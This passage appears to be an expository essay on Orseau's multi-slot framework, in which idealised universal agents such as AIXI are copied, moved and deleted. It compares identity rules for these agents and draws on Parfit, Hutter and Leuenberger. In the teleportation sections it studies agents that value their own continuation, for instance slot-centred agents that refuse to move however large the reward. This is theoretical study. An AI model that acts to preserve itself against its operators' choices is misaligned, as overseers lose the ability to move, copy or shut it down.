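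Wyeth and Hutter propose an alternative reading in which the missing probability represents ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same value as the death reading. But in their example of a safe and a dangerous action, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. They note that the dangerous policy is then worth more than under the death reading. Working out the sum gives 4/3 instead of 2/3. The safe policy is worth 1, so the agent now chooses the dangerous action instead of the safe one.

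### Why the account of death does not extend to copying

Both readings of the missing probability assume a single stream of observations that may stop. A semimeasure can represent deletion because it allows the probabilities of the next observation to sum to less than 1. Copying can make two different observations certain, so their probabilities sum to 2, which is more than a semimeasure allows. Adding a symbol for the end of the stream doesn't help with copying, because there is still only one stream.

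If the operator copies the agent and then erases the original, even the amount of missing probability depends on the counting rule. Viewed from before the copying, the missing probability is 1 if the rule follows the original body, 0 if it follows the new copy, and one half if it weights them equally. If the surviving copy then receives a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 10 with γ = 0.9, the future measured from the moment of erasure is worth 0, 10 and 5 respectively under these rules. The theorems of Martin and colleagues apply in all three cases, but only after someone has chosen the rule.

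## The multi-slot framework: a model in which agents are copied and deleted

In Orseau's multi-slot framework, probabilities still add up to 1 when the environment copies an agent, because they apply to complete outcomes. The outcome of a step specifies which slots the environment copied to which and what each remaining agent observes. If the agent accepts the operator's offer, only one outcome is possible, and it has probability 1: slots 1 and 2 each hold an agent, the first observes a reward of 0, and the second observes a reward of 1. The true environment is therefore well defined even when it copies agents, and the definition of the agent's value has to specify whose rewards count.

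### One step of the protocol

A slot is a numbered place, such as a computer or a robot body, whose memory is either empty or holds one agent. The numbers go on without end, but only finitely many slots hold an agent at the start. Each time step has four stages:

1. Every agent outputs an action and updates its memory. The environment receives all the actions, each labelled with its slot number.
2. For each agent, the environment determines the set of slots that will receive a copy of it. This set may be empty.
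3. All the copying happens at once. A slot that receives no copy is empty afterwards.
4. The environment sends an observation to every agent that now exists.

The environment must be computable, but the agents need not be, so the framework has room for AIXI.

Copying is the only operation the model needs. To keep an agent in slot 1, the environment must copy it to slot 1. Copying the agent to slots 1 and 2 duplicates it, copying it to slot 2 alone moves it, and copying it to no slot deletes it.

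Each slot has at most one source, so the environment cannot merge two agents, but it can swap them by copying slot 1 to slot 2 and slot 2 to slot 1 at the same moment. Copying in sequence would instead leave the same agent in both slots. The number of agents may grow at every step but always stays finite.

The environment copies the contents of slots without reading them, so it can respond to an agent's actions but not to its program or plans. Agents cannot directly observe their slot numbers, the copying, or other agents' actions. An environment may include the slot number in an observation. If it does not, two new copies that receive the same observation have identical memories.

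Copying comes before observation, so the operator's two copies can receive different rewards in the same step that creates them. If observation came first, both copies would start with the same observation and could differ only from the next step on.

### Slot histories and agent histories

Because every slot has at most one source, every agent has exactly one past. Its slot history is the sequence of slots along its lineage. Orseau gives the example 8, 2, 3, 3, 7, in which the environment copied slot 8 to slot 2, slot 2 to slot 3, slot 3 to itself, and slot 3 to slot 7. An agent may have many future slot histories, or none.

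The agent history h is the sequence of actions and observations along the same lineage, without the slot numbers. The agent chooses its next action by applying its policy to h. When the environment moves an agent, the action and observation of a single step occur in different slots. In the last step of Orseau's example, the agent acts in slot 3 and receives its observation in slot 7.

Two agents can have the same agent history. Suppose a single agent starts in slot 1 and follows a policy that always takes action 0. At step 1, the environment copies it to slots 1 and 2, and both copies observe 0. At step 2, the environment leaves the agent in slot 1 in place and copies the agent in slot 2 to slots 2 and 3. The agents in slots 1 and 2 observe 0 again, while the agent in slot 3 observes 1.

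| Slot after step 2 | Slot history | Agent history, as (action, observation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0), (0, 1) |

The agents in slots 1 and 2 arrived by different routes, but they have the same policy and history, so they will take the same next action. Like Dr Evil and his duplicate, neither can know which of the two it is, so each can only estimate its slot. The slot can affect an agent's rewards, because the environment may treat the two slots differently, as it did at step 2. The agent in slot 3 can work out its slot, because no other slot holds its history.

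### Environments without interaction

So far, nothing prevents the agents from affecting one another, since the environment receives all their actions together. Orseau notes that the framework could serve as a general model of many agents. For his results, however, he considers only history-based environments, in which what happens to an agent depends on nothing but its own history, its latest action and the slot numbers involved. With ν for the environment's probabilities, and i→j for the event that it copies slot i to slot j, the condition is

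ν(i→j, o | everything so far) = ν(i→j, o | h, a, i, j)

Here o is the observation that the new agent in slot j receives, and h and a are the history and latest action of the agent in slot i. "Everything so far" includes the actions, copies and observations in all the other slots, and the equation makes them irrelevant. The environment may still use the current step number, because the length of h determines it.

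A game between two copies violates this condition. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which Meulemans and colleagues discuss, two identical copies of an AI agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each copy's reward depends on both choices. In a history-based environment, the other copy's choice could not affect the reward.

Orseau assumed that copies do not interact because a theory of interacting universal agents was out of reach. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists the case of two AIXI agents as unsolved because it violates the grain-of-truth condition. Orseau acknowledges in his conference slides that his framework is only "almost" a multi-agent version of AIXI. If copies do not interact, an agent considering an offer to be copied can calculate what each copy will receive without predicting what the others will do. The construction that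 replaced the copies with a lottery also relied on this lack of interaction.

The restriction excludes much of what people would do with copies of a program. In a history-based environment, what happens to one copy cannot depend on another copy's score, so an operator could not run two copies on the same task and delete the one that scores lower. The operator could only set a fixed standard, such as deleting any copy that scores below 0.5. Copies also cannot send each other messages, divide up a job or draw on a shared budget.

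Competition for hardware is also hard to model. In a deterministic history-based environment, whether one agent moves to slot 5 cannot depend on whether another agent is moving there at the same time. Since slot 5 can have only one source, the environment must assign destinations that never clash, whatever the agents do. This is easy in the model because it has unlimited slots, but the number of real machines is limited. The model also assumes that copying is instantaneous, perfect and requires no resources, and that all agents act in step.

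Orseau suggests that after a copying, we can think of the two agents as living in parallel universes, each with its own single-slot environment. These environments are not independent. If the model starts with one agent in slot 1, as Orseau assumes for his value functions, every later environment continues the same initial one. A single program also has to generate all of them, so the more they differ, the longer that program must be and the less weight it has in a universal prior.

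### An environment that produces every history

A very short program can produce a huge number of different histories. Orseau's universal environment starts with one agent in slot 1. At each step t, it copies the agent in every occupied slot i to two places, slot i and slot i + 2^(t−1). The copy that stays in slot i observes 0, and the copy in the new slot observes 1. The agents' actions have no effect on the copying or the observations.

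At step 1, the environment copies slot 1 to slots 1 and 2, where the agents observe 0 and 1. At step 2, it copies slot 1 to slots 1 and 3, and slot 2 to slots 2 and 4. The agents in slots 1 and 2 observe 0, and those in slots 3 and 4 observe 1. Slots 1, 2, 3 and 4 then hold the observation histories 00, 10, 01 and 11. After t steps there are 2^t agents, one for each possible sequence of t bits.

Orseau proves that this environment simulates every deterministic single-slot environment with observations 0 and 1. A history is consistent with such an environment q if q would have returned exactly the observations in the history in response to its actions. The theorem is that for every q, after every step t, exactly one of the slots from 1 to 2^t holds an agent whose history is consistent with q.

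The proof is by induction. Before the first step there is one agent with an empty history, which is consistent with every q. Now suppose that after step t − 1 exactly one slot, i, holds a history consistent with q. The agent in slot i takes an action, for which q would return either 0 or 1. If q would return 0, only the copy that stays in slot i has a history consistent with q. If q would return 1, only the copy in slot i + 2^(t−1) does. Every other agent's history already contains an observation that q would not have returned, and both of its copies inherit that observation, so they are inconsistent with q too. Therefore exactly one slot holds a history consistent with q after step t.

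Let q be an environment that returns the agent's last action as the next observation. Suppose the agents' policy is to take action 1 at the first step and, after observing 1, to take action 0. In q, the observations would be 1 and then 0, which is the history in slot 2. The agent in slot 2 has seen its environment repeat both of its actions, even though the universal environment ignores actions. Under a different policy, the history that matches q may be in a different slot, but there is always one such slot.

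Orseau points out that the theorem would fail if agents received their observations before being copied, because both copies would then have the same history.

One-bit observations are enough for complicated tasks because a longer observation can arrive one bit at a time, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* points out for AIXI in general. So one slot holds an agent whose history so far is that of playing chess, and another holds an agent whose history is that of driving a car. Orseau ends his slides by asking how AIXI would behave in the universal environment, and the theorem gives a partial answer. AIXI's choice depends only on its history, so at every moment one copy acts exactly as AIXI would in a chess environment. At the next step, one of that copy's two successors continues the game, while the other receives an observation that does not belong to the game.

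The idea of running everything at once is older than Orseau's environment. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a short program that runs all computable universes by dividing its time among them. The first universe's program gets every second step of computation, the next gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Schmidhuber argues that this takes less information than computing one arbitrarily chosen universe, because almost all individual universes have no short description. Orseau's environment is simpler still, since it runs none of these programs and only produces every sequence of bits. It saves information in the same way, because a few lines of code describe it however long the sequences become.

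### The contrast with a fair coin

As with the operator's offer, the comparison with a coin fails because all the outcomes occur. After two tosses of a fair coin, only one of the four possible histories has occurred, while the universal environment has produced all four.

| Observations | Probability that a fair coin gives them | Probability that some slot holds them in the universal environment |
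|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1 (slot 1) |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1 (slot 2) |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1 (slot 3) |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1 (slot 4) |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

The difference affects how an agent learns. An agent that does not know which multi-slot environment it is in can give each computable one a weight of 2^(−K), as AIXI does with single-slot environments. The fair coin's weight halves with every observation, but the universal environment's weight stays the same, because some slot was certain to hold whatever history the agent observes. Orseau concludes that the universal environment's probability of being the true one never changes, and he thinks this raises questions about what anyone can know about the world.

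Suppose the true environment is deterministic and has a 30-bit program, while the fair coin and the universal environment have 20-bit programs, so both start with 1,024 times the weight of the true environment. After 30 observations, the coin's weight is about a millionth of the true environment's, but the universal environment's weight is still 1,024 times the true environment's, and further evidence will not change that ratio.

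Cosmologists face a similar problem. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) writes that, according to current theories, the world is so big that all possible observations are made. He asks what could then count as evidence against such a theory, and answers that we have to take observation selection effects into account.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, proposes that a theory should include a model of where the observer is. His example is the sequence 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, the binary numbers written one after another. It contains every finite string of bits, including any finite description of our universe, but nobody can use it to predict anything without knowing which part of the sequence describes us. Specifying that part takes as much information as describing the universe directly.

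The same is true of slots. In the universal environment, the slot number minus 1, written in binary and read from right to left, is the agent's observation history. For slot 3, this is 2, or 10 in binary, which gives 01. Specifying the slot therefore takes about t bits for most histories of t bits. If we count these bits as part of the hypothesis, its weight halves with each observation, just as the coin's does. A few locations are easy to describe, such as "always slot 1". But a hypothesis that includes this location predicts an endless run of 0s, so an observation of 1 would refute it. The universal environment avoids refutation only if its weight does not depend on the agent's location in it.

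### Why the hypothesis does not change the agent's choice

An agent can give nearly all its weight to the universal environment and still choose well. Under this hypothesis, the copies receive the same observations whatever the agent does now or later, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't change their ranking.

Suppose the reward equals the observation, γ is 0.9, and the agent weights its two copies equally. The universal environment is then worth 0.5 per step, or 5 in total after discounting, whichever action the agent takes. In the 30-bit environment, let action 1 be worth 6 and action 0 be worth 4. If the universal environment has 1,024 times the weight of the 30-bit one, the overall values are about 5.001 for action 1 and 4.999 for action 0. The agent therefore takes action 1, as it would if it had never considered the universal environment.

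The agreement depends on exact calculation, because the difference between the two actions has shrunk from 2 to about 0.002. An agent that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best, as the limit-computable versions of AIXI may do, could take action 0 every time unless its tolerance shrinks.

Orseau mentions a variant that would have some predictive power, in which the action determines which copy receives which observation. For example, after action 0 the copy that stays observes 0 and the new copy observes 1, and after action 1 the observations are swapped. Every sequence of bits still occurs, so this environment is just as hard to refute. Whether the swap affects the agent's choice depends on which copies the agent counts. An agent that counts only the rewards on its present slot receives 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, so it has a reason to take action 1. For an agent that weights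 both copies equally, either action is worth 0.5 at that step, so the swap makes no difference.

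## Which copies count as the agent's future

AIMU maximises its own future rewards, but when an agent can be copied, someone has to define which rewards are its own. Orseau lists many possible rules. An agent in slot i could count only the observations on slot 1, or only those on slot i. It could count the first of its copies, or all of them with some weighting. It could also count every agent that has the same history, or every agent that shares an ancestor with it. Some rules are odd, such as counting a different prime-numbered slot at every step, or counting all agents that have ever output the actions 11011.

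Orseau finds that none of these rules is the obvious translation of AIMU, and nothing in the mathematics excludes the odd ones. He develops two kinds of agent in detail. A "contentist" agent identifies itself with the information in its memory, wherever that information goes, while a "locationist" agent identifies itself with a place in the hardware. He regards these as extremes, with mixtures possible in between. In his view, an agent's identity consists in how it plans its future, so choosing its value function also determines its identity.

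### Estimating the current slot

Because an agent cannot observe its slot directly, it estimates the slot from its history:

P_i(h) = ν(the agent in slot i has history h) / Σ_j ν(the agent in slot j has history h)

In a deterministic environment, each term is 1 or 0, so the denominator is the number of agents with history h. If two copies have identical histories, each assigns probability one half to each of the two possible slots. If one copy then observes something the other does not, it assigns probability 1 to its own slot.

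In a random environment, the formula uses the expected number of agents. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the environment leaves an agent in slot 1 or copies it to slots 1 and 2, and no observation reveals the result. Slot 1 holds the history with probability 1 and slot 2 holds it with probability 1/2, so the estimates are 2/3 for slot 1 and 1/3 for slot 2.

The even split between identical copies follows the principle of indifference, which Adam Elga defends for Dr Evil and his duplicate in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (2005), Weatherson objects that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk by treating unknown odds as equal odds. He adds that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

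The objection applies to Orseau's formula too. Half of the agents with a given history are uncontroversially in slot 1, but μ specifies only that slots 1 and 2 are both certain to hold that history. To turn the proportion into a probability that a particular agent is in slot 1, Orseau needs a principle of indifference, which μ does not supply.

### Counting the bits that locate an observer

Orseau relates the slot estimate to Hutter's work on locating an observer within a theory, published as *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (2011). The argument also appears in Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. Astronomers replaced an Earth-centred universe with a Sun-centred one, and later with one that has billions of galaxies. Some physicists now propose many universes. Each larger world leaves our location in it unexplained, and theories of the largest ones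 lose their predictive power, as does a theory that generates the sequence of all binary numbers.

Hutter therefore requires a theory to include two programs. The first, q, computes the whole universe, and the second, s, extracts one observer's observations from the output of q. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, he selects the one with the smallest total:

Length(q) + Length(s)

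The heliocentric model makes q simpler than the geocentric model does, but s must convert the planets' positions into what an astronomer sees from the Earth. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one is better only if it saves more bits in q than the conversion adds to s.

Specifying one person's location in our universe takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so about 75 bits can pick out the Sun. Picking out the Earth from the eight planets takes another 3 bits, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111. Hutter guesses that a naive program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might need only a tenth of that. Specifying where we are therefore adds little to the length of a theory of a huge universe, unless that universe contains every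 possible sequence of observations.

Orseau's estimate gives equal weight to all slots with the same history, however long their descriptions are. An agent could instead weight each location program s by 2^(−Length(s)), as AIXI weights environments. Suppose the environment copies an agent from slot 1 to two places, slot 1 and a slot with a random 20-bit number. If both copies observe the same thing, Orseau's estimate is one half for each slot. With the length-based weights, the agent would assign slot 1 roughly a million times the probability of the other slot.

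Length-based weights would also determine what the agent expects before it is copied. The instruction "stay in slot 1" is shorter than "stay in slot 1 until step 873 and then follow the new copy", so the agent would mostly expect to stay. Hutter does not apply his principle to copies, though. He assumes that an observer's experience is one sequence of bits that grows with time, and copying breaks that assumption.

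Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, uses location programs to revise Bostrom's simulation argument. In a simple count, the probability that we live in a simulation is the share of human lives that are simulated. Leuenberger weights the number of lives of each kind by how easily a program can extract such minds from the complete physical history of the universe. If there were 1,000 simulated lives for every real one, the simple count would give 99.9 per cent. But if each simulated mind took 10 more bits to extract than a real one, the probability would be about 49 per cent.

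### The copy-centred agent

The copy-centred agent counts the observations of all its direct copies, but it cannot give each copy a weight of 1, because the total reward may be infinite. Suppose the environment copies every agent into two at every step, and every copy receives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each step's discounted total is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times the previous one, so the sum diverges. If every copy received 0.5 instead, the sum would still diverge, so the agent could not prefer the better future. A γ below one half would make the sum converge in this example, but the framework sets no limit on the number of copies per step.

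Orseau therefore divides a weight of 1 among the copies. He chooses equal shares, and calls this choice arbitrary. If the agent is in slot i, its copy in slot j has the weight

P_ij(h,a) = μ(i→j | h,a,i,j) / Σ_k μ(i→k | h,a,i,k)

In a deterministic environment, this is 1 divided by the number of copies. The value of action a is then

V_cpy(h,a) = Σ_i P_i(h) Σ_j P_ij(h,a) Σ_o μ(i→j, o | h,a,i,j) [ r(o) + γ V_cpy(h,a,o) ]

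The parts of the formula, from left to right, are the agent's estimate of its slot, the weights on the copies it would have if it were in that slot, and an average over what each copy may observe. The bracketed expression is the same as in AIMU's recursion. The formula gives 0.5 for the operator's offer in which one copy receives 1 and the other 0.

The probability μ(i→j, o | …) must stay in the formula even though the weights already account for copying. Suppose the environment deletes the agent with probability one half and otherwise keeps one copy. That copy has a weight of 1 but exists only with probability one half, so the formula correctly multiplies its rewards by one half.

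However, the formula gives the wrong result when the environment picks the destination at random. Suppose the environment always moves the agent, with probability 1/2 to slot 2 and 1/2 to slot 3. There is always one agent, so the weights should total 1. But the formula multiplies each slot's copy weight of 1/2 by the 1/2 probability of the move, so each slot gets 1/4 and the total is 1/2. With 100 equally likely destinations, the total would be 1/100. Averaging over the copies within each possible outcome, and then over the outcomes, would avoid this error. The error does not occur in deterministic environments, including those in Orseau's teleportation experiments.

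### Two slot-centred agents

Locationist agents come in two versions. The static slot-centred agent counts only the rewards on one slot, i, which its designer fixes in advance:

V_sta,i(h,a) = Σ_o μ(i→i, o | h,a, always in slot i) [ r(o) + γ V_sta,i(h,a,o) ]

Orseau compares the slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to maximise while ignoring every other account. The copies inherit this goal, so a copy in slot 2 also acts for the benefit of slot 1. The condition "always in slot i" means the agent evaluates actions as if it had never left the slot. If its history rules this out, Orseau sets the probabilities to 0. Every action is then worth 0 to that copy, so the tie-breaking rule determines what it does.

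The formula also requires the agent to stay in slot i from now on. It excludes rewards that the slot receives after another agent moves in, or after the same agent leaves and returns. To count them, the agent would have to predict the actions of other agents that might occupy the slot, which is part of the unsolved problem of interacting universal agents.

The dynamic slot-centred agent counts the rewards on whichever slot it occupies now. Since it may not know which slot that is, it averages over its estimate:

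V_dyn(h,a) = Σ_i P_i(h) V_dyn,i(h,a)

V_dyn,i(h,a) = Σ_o μ(i→i, o | h,a,i) [ r(o) + γ V_dyn,i(h,a,o,a*) ]

Here a* is the action with the highest V_dyn after the longer history h,a,o. The second formula keeps i fixed at all future steps, so the agent keeps valuing the slot it occupied when it made the calculation. But a* comes from the first formula, in which the later agent estimates its slot again.

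### Predicting what the copies will do

Orseau separates the slot from the later action because of time consistency, which requires that an agent's prediction of what it will do in a future situation match what it does if that situation arises. An agent that knows its slot before being copied may not know it afterwards, so it cannot assume that its successor will have the same information.

Suppose an agent knows it is alone in slot 1 and is offered the chance to be copied. If it refuses, it stays there and receives a reward of 0.7 at the second step. If it accepts, the environment copies it to slots 1 and 2, where both copies observe the same thing at the first step. At the second step, each copy chooses between two actions. Action 0 gives a copy a reward of 1 if it is in slot 1 and 0 if it is in slot 2. Action 1 gives it 0.5 in slot 1 and 1 in slot 2. These are the only rewards, and they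 all arrive at the second step, so we can ignore discounting.

The agent in slot 1 would like its successor there to take action 0 and receive 1. But a dynamic slot-centred successor gives each slot a probability of one half, so it values action 0 at 0.5 and action 1 at 0.75. It therefore takes action 1 and receives 0.5 in slot 1. An agent that carried its own slot estimate forward would wrongly expect to receive 1 and accept the offer, while the time-consistent agent predicts 0.5 and refuses.

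| Agent | Its successors' action | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, slot 1 | 0 | 1 | Accept |
| Dynamic | 1 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Copy-centred | 1 | 0.75 | Accept |

The static agent doesn't have this difficulty, because its definition specifies the slot and its successors act as if they were in that slot. The agent in slot 2 therefore also takes action 0 and receives nothing.

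Time consistency in this sense guarantees only that the prediction is correct, so the earlier and later agents can still want different things. For example, if the dynamic agent could force its successors to take action 0, accepting would be worth 1 to it, but each successor would prefer action 1.

### Testing the equal weights

The copy-centred agent also estimates its slot again after each step, which can change the weights of the copies. Suppose the environment copies an agent in slot 1 to slots 1 and 2, and both copies observe the same thing. At the next step, the environment keeps the agent in slot 1 and copies the agent in slot 2 to slots 2 and 3. The rewards that arrive with the second copying have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for slots 1, 2 and 3, as in the earlier example where the weight was divided at each copying.

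One step later, the weights depend on the histories. If the observations at the second copying were also identical, three agents share the same history and the slot estimate gives each a weight of 1/3. Slot 1's share of the agent's future has then fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, even though there has been no further copying.

If the observations at the second copying differ, the formula divides the total weight of each group of agents with the same history equally within the group:

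| Observations at the second copying | Slot 1, one step later | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only slot 1 differs | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only slot 3 differs | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| All different | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An irrelevant detail can therefore change the agent's decision. Suppose that, one step after the second copying, the copies in slots 2 and 3 each receive a reward of 1 and the copy in slot 1 receives nothing. An agent that refused the whole procedure would receive 0.6 at that step. If all the copies see a blue light at the second copying, accepting is worth 2/3 before discounting, so the agent accepts. If the copy in slot 1 sees a red light instead, accepting is worth 1/2 and the agent refuses, even though the light doesn't affect any reward.

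Orseau says that the slot estimate must not pass through the recursion because the later agent will not have it. This justifies using the later agent's own estimate to predict its action, but the earlier agent could still value the results with its original weights, as the dynamic slot-centred agent does with its original slot. The weights would then stay at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 whatever colour the lights were, but the agent would disagree with its successors in the way the dynamic agent does.

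The later agents could remove the disagreement by using the same lineage weights to estimate which slot they are in. Any agent that knows μ can calculate these weights from its history without remembering a slot number. The copy-centred agent would then face an ordinary lottery, like the single-slot environment that replaced the copies earlier. But three agents with identical memories would each be 50 per cent confident of being in slot 1, contrary to Elga's principle. A designer who divides the weight equally at each copying has to give up either indifference between identical copies or weights that irrelevant observations do not affect.

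### Caring about copies or expecting to be one

Orseau describes a version of the operator's offer for people. Someone will duplicate you while you sleep and move the copies to separate rooms. The copy in the blue room will wake up with $100,000, and the copy in the red room will die painlessly. If the copies have equal weights, the offer is worth half the value of the richer life. The weights can mean either that you care equally about both copies or that you expect to become one of them, with an even chance of waking up rich.

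The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Orseau cites. *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from the book, begins with a journey to Mars by a teleporter like the one Orseau describes. In a second version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart. He will die within days, but his replica on Mars, which he can talk to on a screen, has forty years to live.

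Parfit claims that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". He rejects the natural conclusion that his prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, even though he and his replica seem to be different people, since the replica does not feel it when Parfit pinches himself.

Parfit separates survival from identity because of a case of division. *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (Gustafsson 2021) retells the case, in which surgeons transplant each half of Parfit's brain into a different brother's body. Both of the resulting people seem to remember his life and have his character. His relation to each of them appears to contain what matters in survival, but one person cannot be identical with two people. Parfit concludes that what matters is Relation R, which consists of psychological connections such as memory and intention, or overlapping chains of them,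 with the right kind of cause.

Relation R fits the contentist agent, since each copy starts with the whole memory of its source. The locationist agent is closer to Parfit's Physical Criterion, under which a person continues to exist if enough of the brain does. The match is only rough, because a slot stands for a robot's body or computer, which can keep running after the environment has replaced its contents.

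Parfit's view favours the first reading of equal weights. An agent can expect to become one copy without knowing which only if there is a fact about which one it will become. Parfit, a reductionist, holds that personal identity consists entirely of more particular facts, such as physical and psychological continuity. *What Matters in Survival*, a set of lecture notes on his argument, concludes that there is no fact about which description of the division is true. AIMU already knows everything μ implies about the copies, so on this view it has nothing left to be uncertain about.

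But Relation R does not justify the weights of one half. It holds between the original and each copy, and making a second copy does not break any of the memories or intentions that link the first copy to the original. If the agent's concern for a copy depends on this relation, each copy should count as much as a single successor would, and the sums become infinite again. Orseau's equal shares make the value finite, but they are an addition to Parfit's theory.

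David Lewis's account of division offers some support for the second reading. Lewis held that two people exist even before the division and share the same body and thoughts until then. Each has only one future, so there could be a fact about which copy each will be. Lewis wanted to preserve the idea that identity is what matters in survival. Parfit replied in 1976 that the two people share their present stage, which is psychologically continuous with both futures, so the relation that matters still connects two different people.

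The second reading may also be tenable without any claim about identity. *Algorithmic Idealism I* assigns probabilities to what an observer in a given state will experience next, and treats all physical realisations of that state alike. It does not assume that a person persists from one state to the next, and it rejects the inference from "the same information" to "the same person". An agent could use such probabilities to plan, but the theory that supplies them determines whether each copy gets one half.

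### Ancestors, siblings and other minds

Gustafsson argues that no purely psychological relation can be what matters. If the chain of memories has to run in one direction through time, a sleeping pill that erases the last half-hour of the evening would be as bad as a fatal poison, because the person who wakes up would remember nothing of that half-hour and so no chain would connect them to the person who lived through it. If the chain may run backwards and then forwards, the two people produced by a division would each have a special concern for the other, because both are connected to the original. Gustafsson finds both results implausible and concludes that the connections must depend on the physical continuity of a brain.

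Two of Orseau's rules correspond to these options. The copy-centred agent counts only its own later copies, so the chain runs only forwards. The other rule counts all agents with a common ancestor, so the chain can run back to that ancestor and then forwards. In an environment that starts with one agent, this rule includes every agent, because they all descend from the first. The copy-centred agent avoids the sleeping-pill problem because Orseau's agents always keep their whole history.

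A copy-centred agent would disagree with Parfit about the Branch-Line Case. *Reasons and Persons* allows that the dying original's relation to the replica contains what matters, but an agent that knows it is the doomed original has no later copies after its deletion, so it gives no weight to the replica's forty years on Mars. The result is different if the two copies have identical histories, since each then has an even chance of being the one that survives. Gustafsson says that Parfit does not extend his view of the dying original to two copies that both live for a long time, and calls this somewhat arbitrary. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's own definitions make Relation R hold across branches as well as along them.

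Parfit also imagines dividing his mind during a physics exam to work on two calculations separately for ten minutes, then reuniting it and remembering both. The multi-slot framework can represent the division but not the reunion, because it does not allow copies to merge.

Leuenberger replaces Relation R with a number. He represents a person at one moment by a mind-state, which is an encoding of the state of the brain. The weight that someone in mind-state a should give to the well-being of mind-state b is, up to a constant factor,

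w(b|a) ≈ 2^(−K(b|a))

where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b when given a. To decide whether to use a teleporter, Leuenberger compares the expected weight of the traveller's later mind-state with the weight it would have if the traveller stayed at home. A ratio near 1 makes teleportation an acceptable way to travel, and a ratio near 0 makes it equivalent to suicide.

This rule would not generally give two copies equal weights. A copy whose later state takes 3 more bits to produce than the other's has about an eighth of the other's weight. Two copies in exactly the same state would count only once, because the sum includes each mind-state once. The formula also applies to other people, since it does not require a and b to belong to the same person. Leuenberger accepts this, and proposes using the average weights between and within lives to decide whether egoism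 or utilitarianism is more rational.

Nobody can currently calculate these weights, and Leuenberger calls finding an efficient approximation the "grand challenge" for his theory. The unknown constant can also change the agent's choice. In the operator's offer, a factor of two between the copies' weights would change the value of accepting from one half to either one third or two thirds. If refusing is worth 0.6, the agent would refuse at one half but accept at two thirds.

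## What the agents choose when they can teleport

In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau puts his agents into two environments that reward them for changing slots. In both, action 0 keeps the agent where it is. In the cut/paste environment, action 1 moves the agent to another slot. In the copy/paste/delayed-delete environment, action 1 creates a copy in another slot, and the environment deletes the agent in the old slot one step later.

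Orseau's conference slides illustrate both procedures with two identical robots. Robot B starts on stand-by with an empty memory. In a cut/paste, robot A stops all its processes, transfers its whole memory to B, and then erases its own. In the other procedure, both robots run for a moment before A erases its memory. Leuenberger expects such questions to become relevant once intelligent agents on electronic devices can teleport over the internet.

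According to the slides, if a rational agent turns down a reward for an action, either the reward was too small or something else about the action meant that the agent that acts would not receive it. To rule out the first explanation, Orseau asks whether any reward, however high, would make the agent accept.

Let R be the reward for taking action 1 and R′ the reward for staying. The observation is simply the reward, and the environment repeats the offer at every step. Each of Orseau's agents also has a learning version, which starts without knowing the environment. When R′ is above 0, they choose as follows:

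| Agent | Cut/paste | Copy/paste/delayed-delete |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred AIMU | Moves if R > R′ | Copies if R > 11R′ (with γ = 0.9) |
| Static slot-centred AIMU, slot 1 | Stays | Stays |
| Dynamic slot-centred AIMU | Stays | Stays |
| AIXI, after a suitable history | Moves if R exceeds R′ by a small margin | Copies if R exceeds R′ by a small margin |
| Copy-centred learner that considers only copying environments | No result | Copies if R > 11R′ (with γ = 0.9) |
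| Static slot-centred learner that considers only copying environments, with R = R′ | No result | Continues any computable policy that an operator has imposed for long enough |

### Moving without leaving a copy

In the cut/paste environment, an agent that takes action 1 in slot i moves to slot i + 1. There is always exactly one agent, so the copy-centred agent gives its single successor a weight of 1. The same offers follow in either slot, so future rewards add the same amount to the value of both actions, and the choice depends only on the immediate reward. The agent moves if R is greater than R′.

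Both slot-centred agents stay. Moving takes the agent out of the slot whose rewards it counts, so moving is worth 0 however large R is. Staying is worth more than 0 whenever R′ is greater than 0, so a reward of 0.001 per step is enough to keep the agent in place even when moving would bring a million. If R′ is 0, both actions are worth 0, and the agent still stays because Orseau's tie-breaking rule favours action 0, which is staying.

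The dynamic agent values whichever slot it currently occupies. If an operator forced it from slot 1 into slot 2, it would refuse to leave slot 2. Since it knows the environment, it can work out its slot by counting its past moves.

The slides distinguish this kind of teleportation from a "wormhole" version, in which the subject travels continuously through a shortcut in space without being scanned or duplicated. Orseau asks whether the two really differ, and whether ordinary movement differs from either. His framework represents all three as a copy from slot i to slot i + 1 and nowhere else. An agent in the model could not distinguish them by its observations, and every value function treats them the same.

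### The price of a copy that lasts one step

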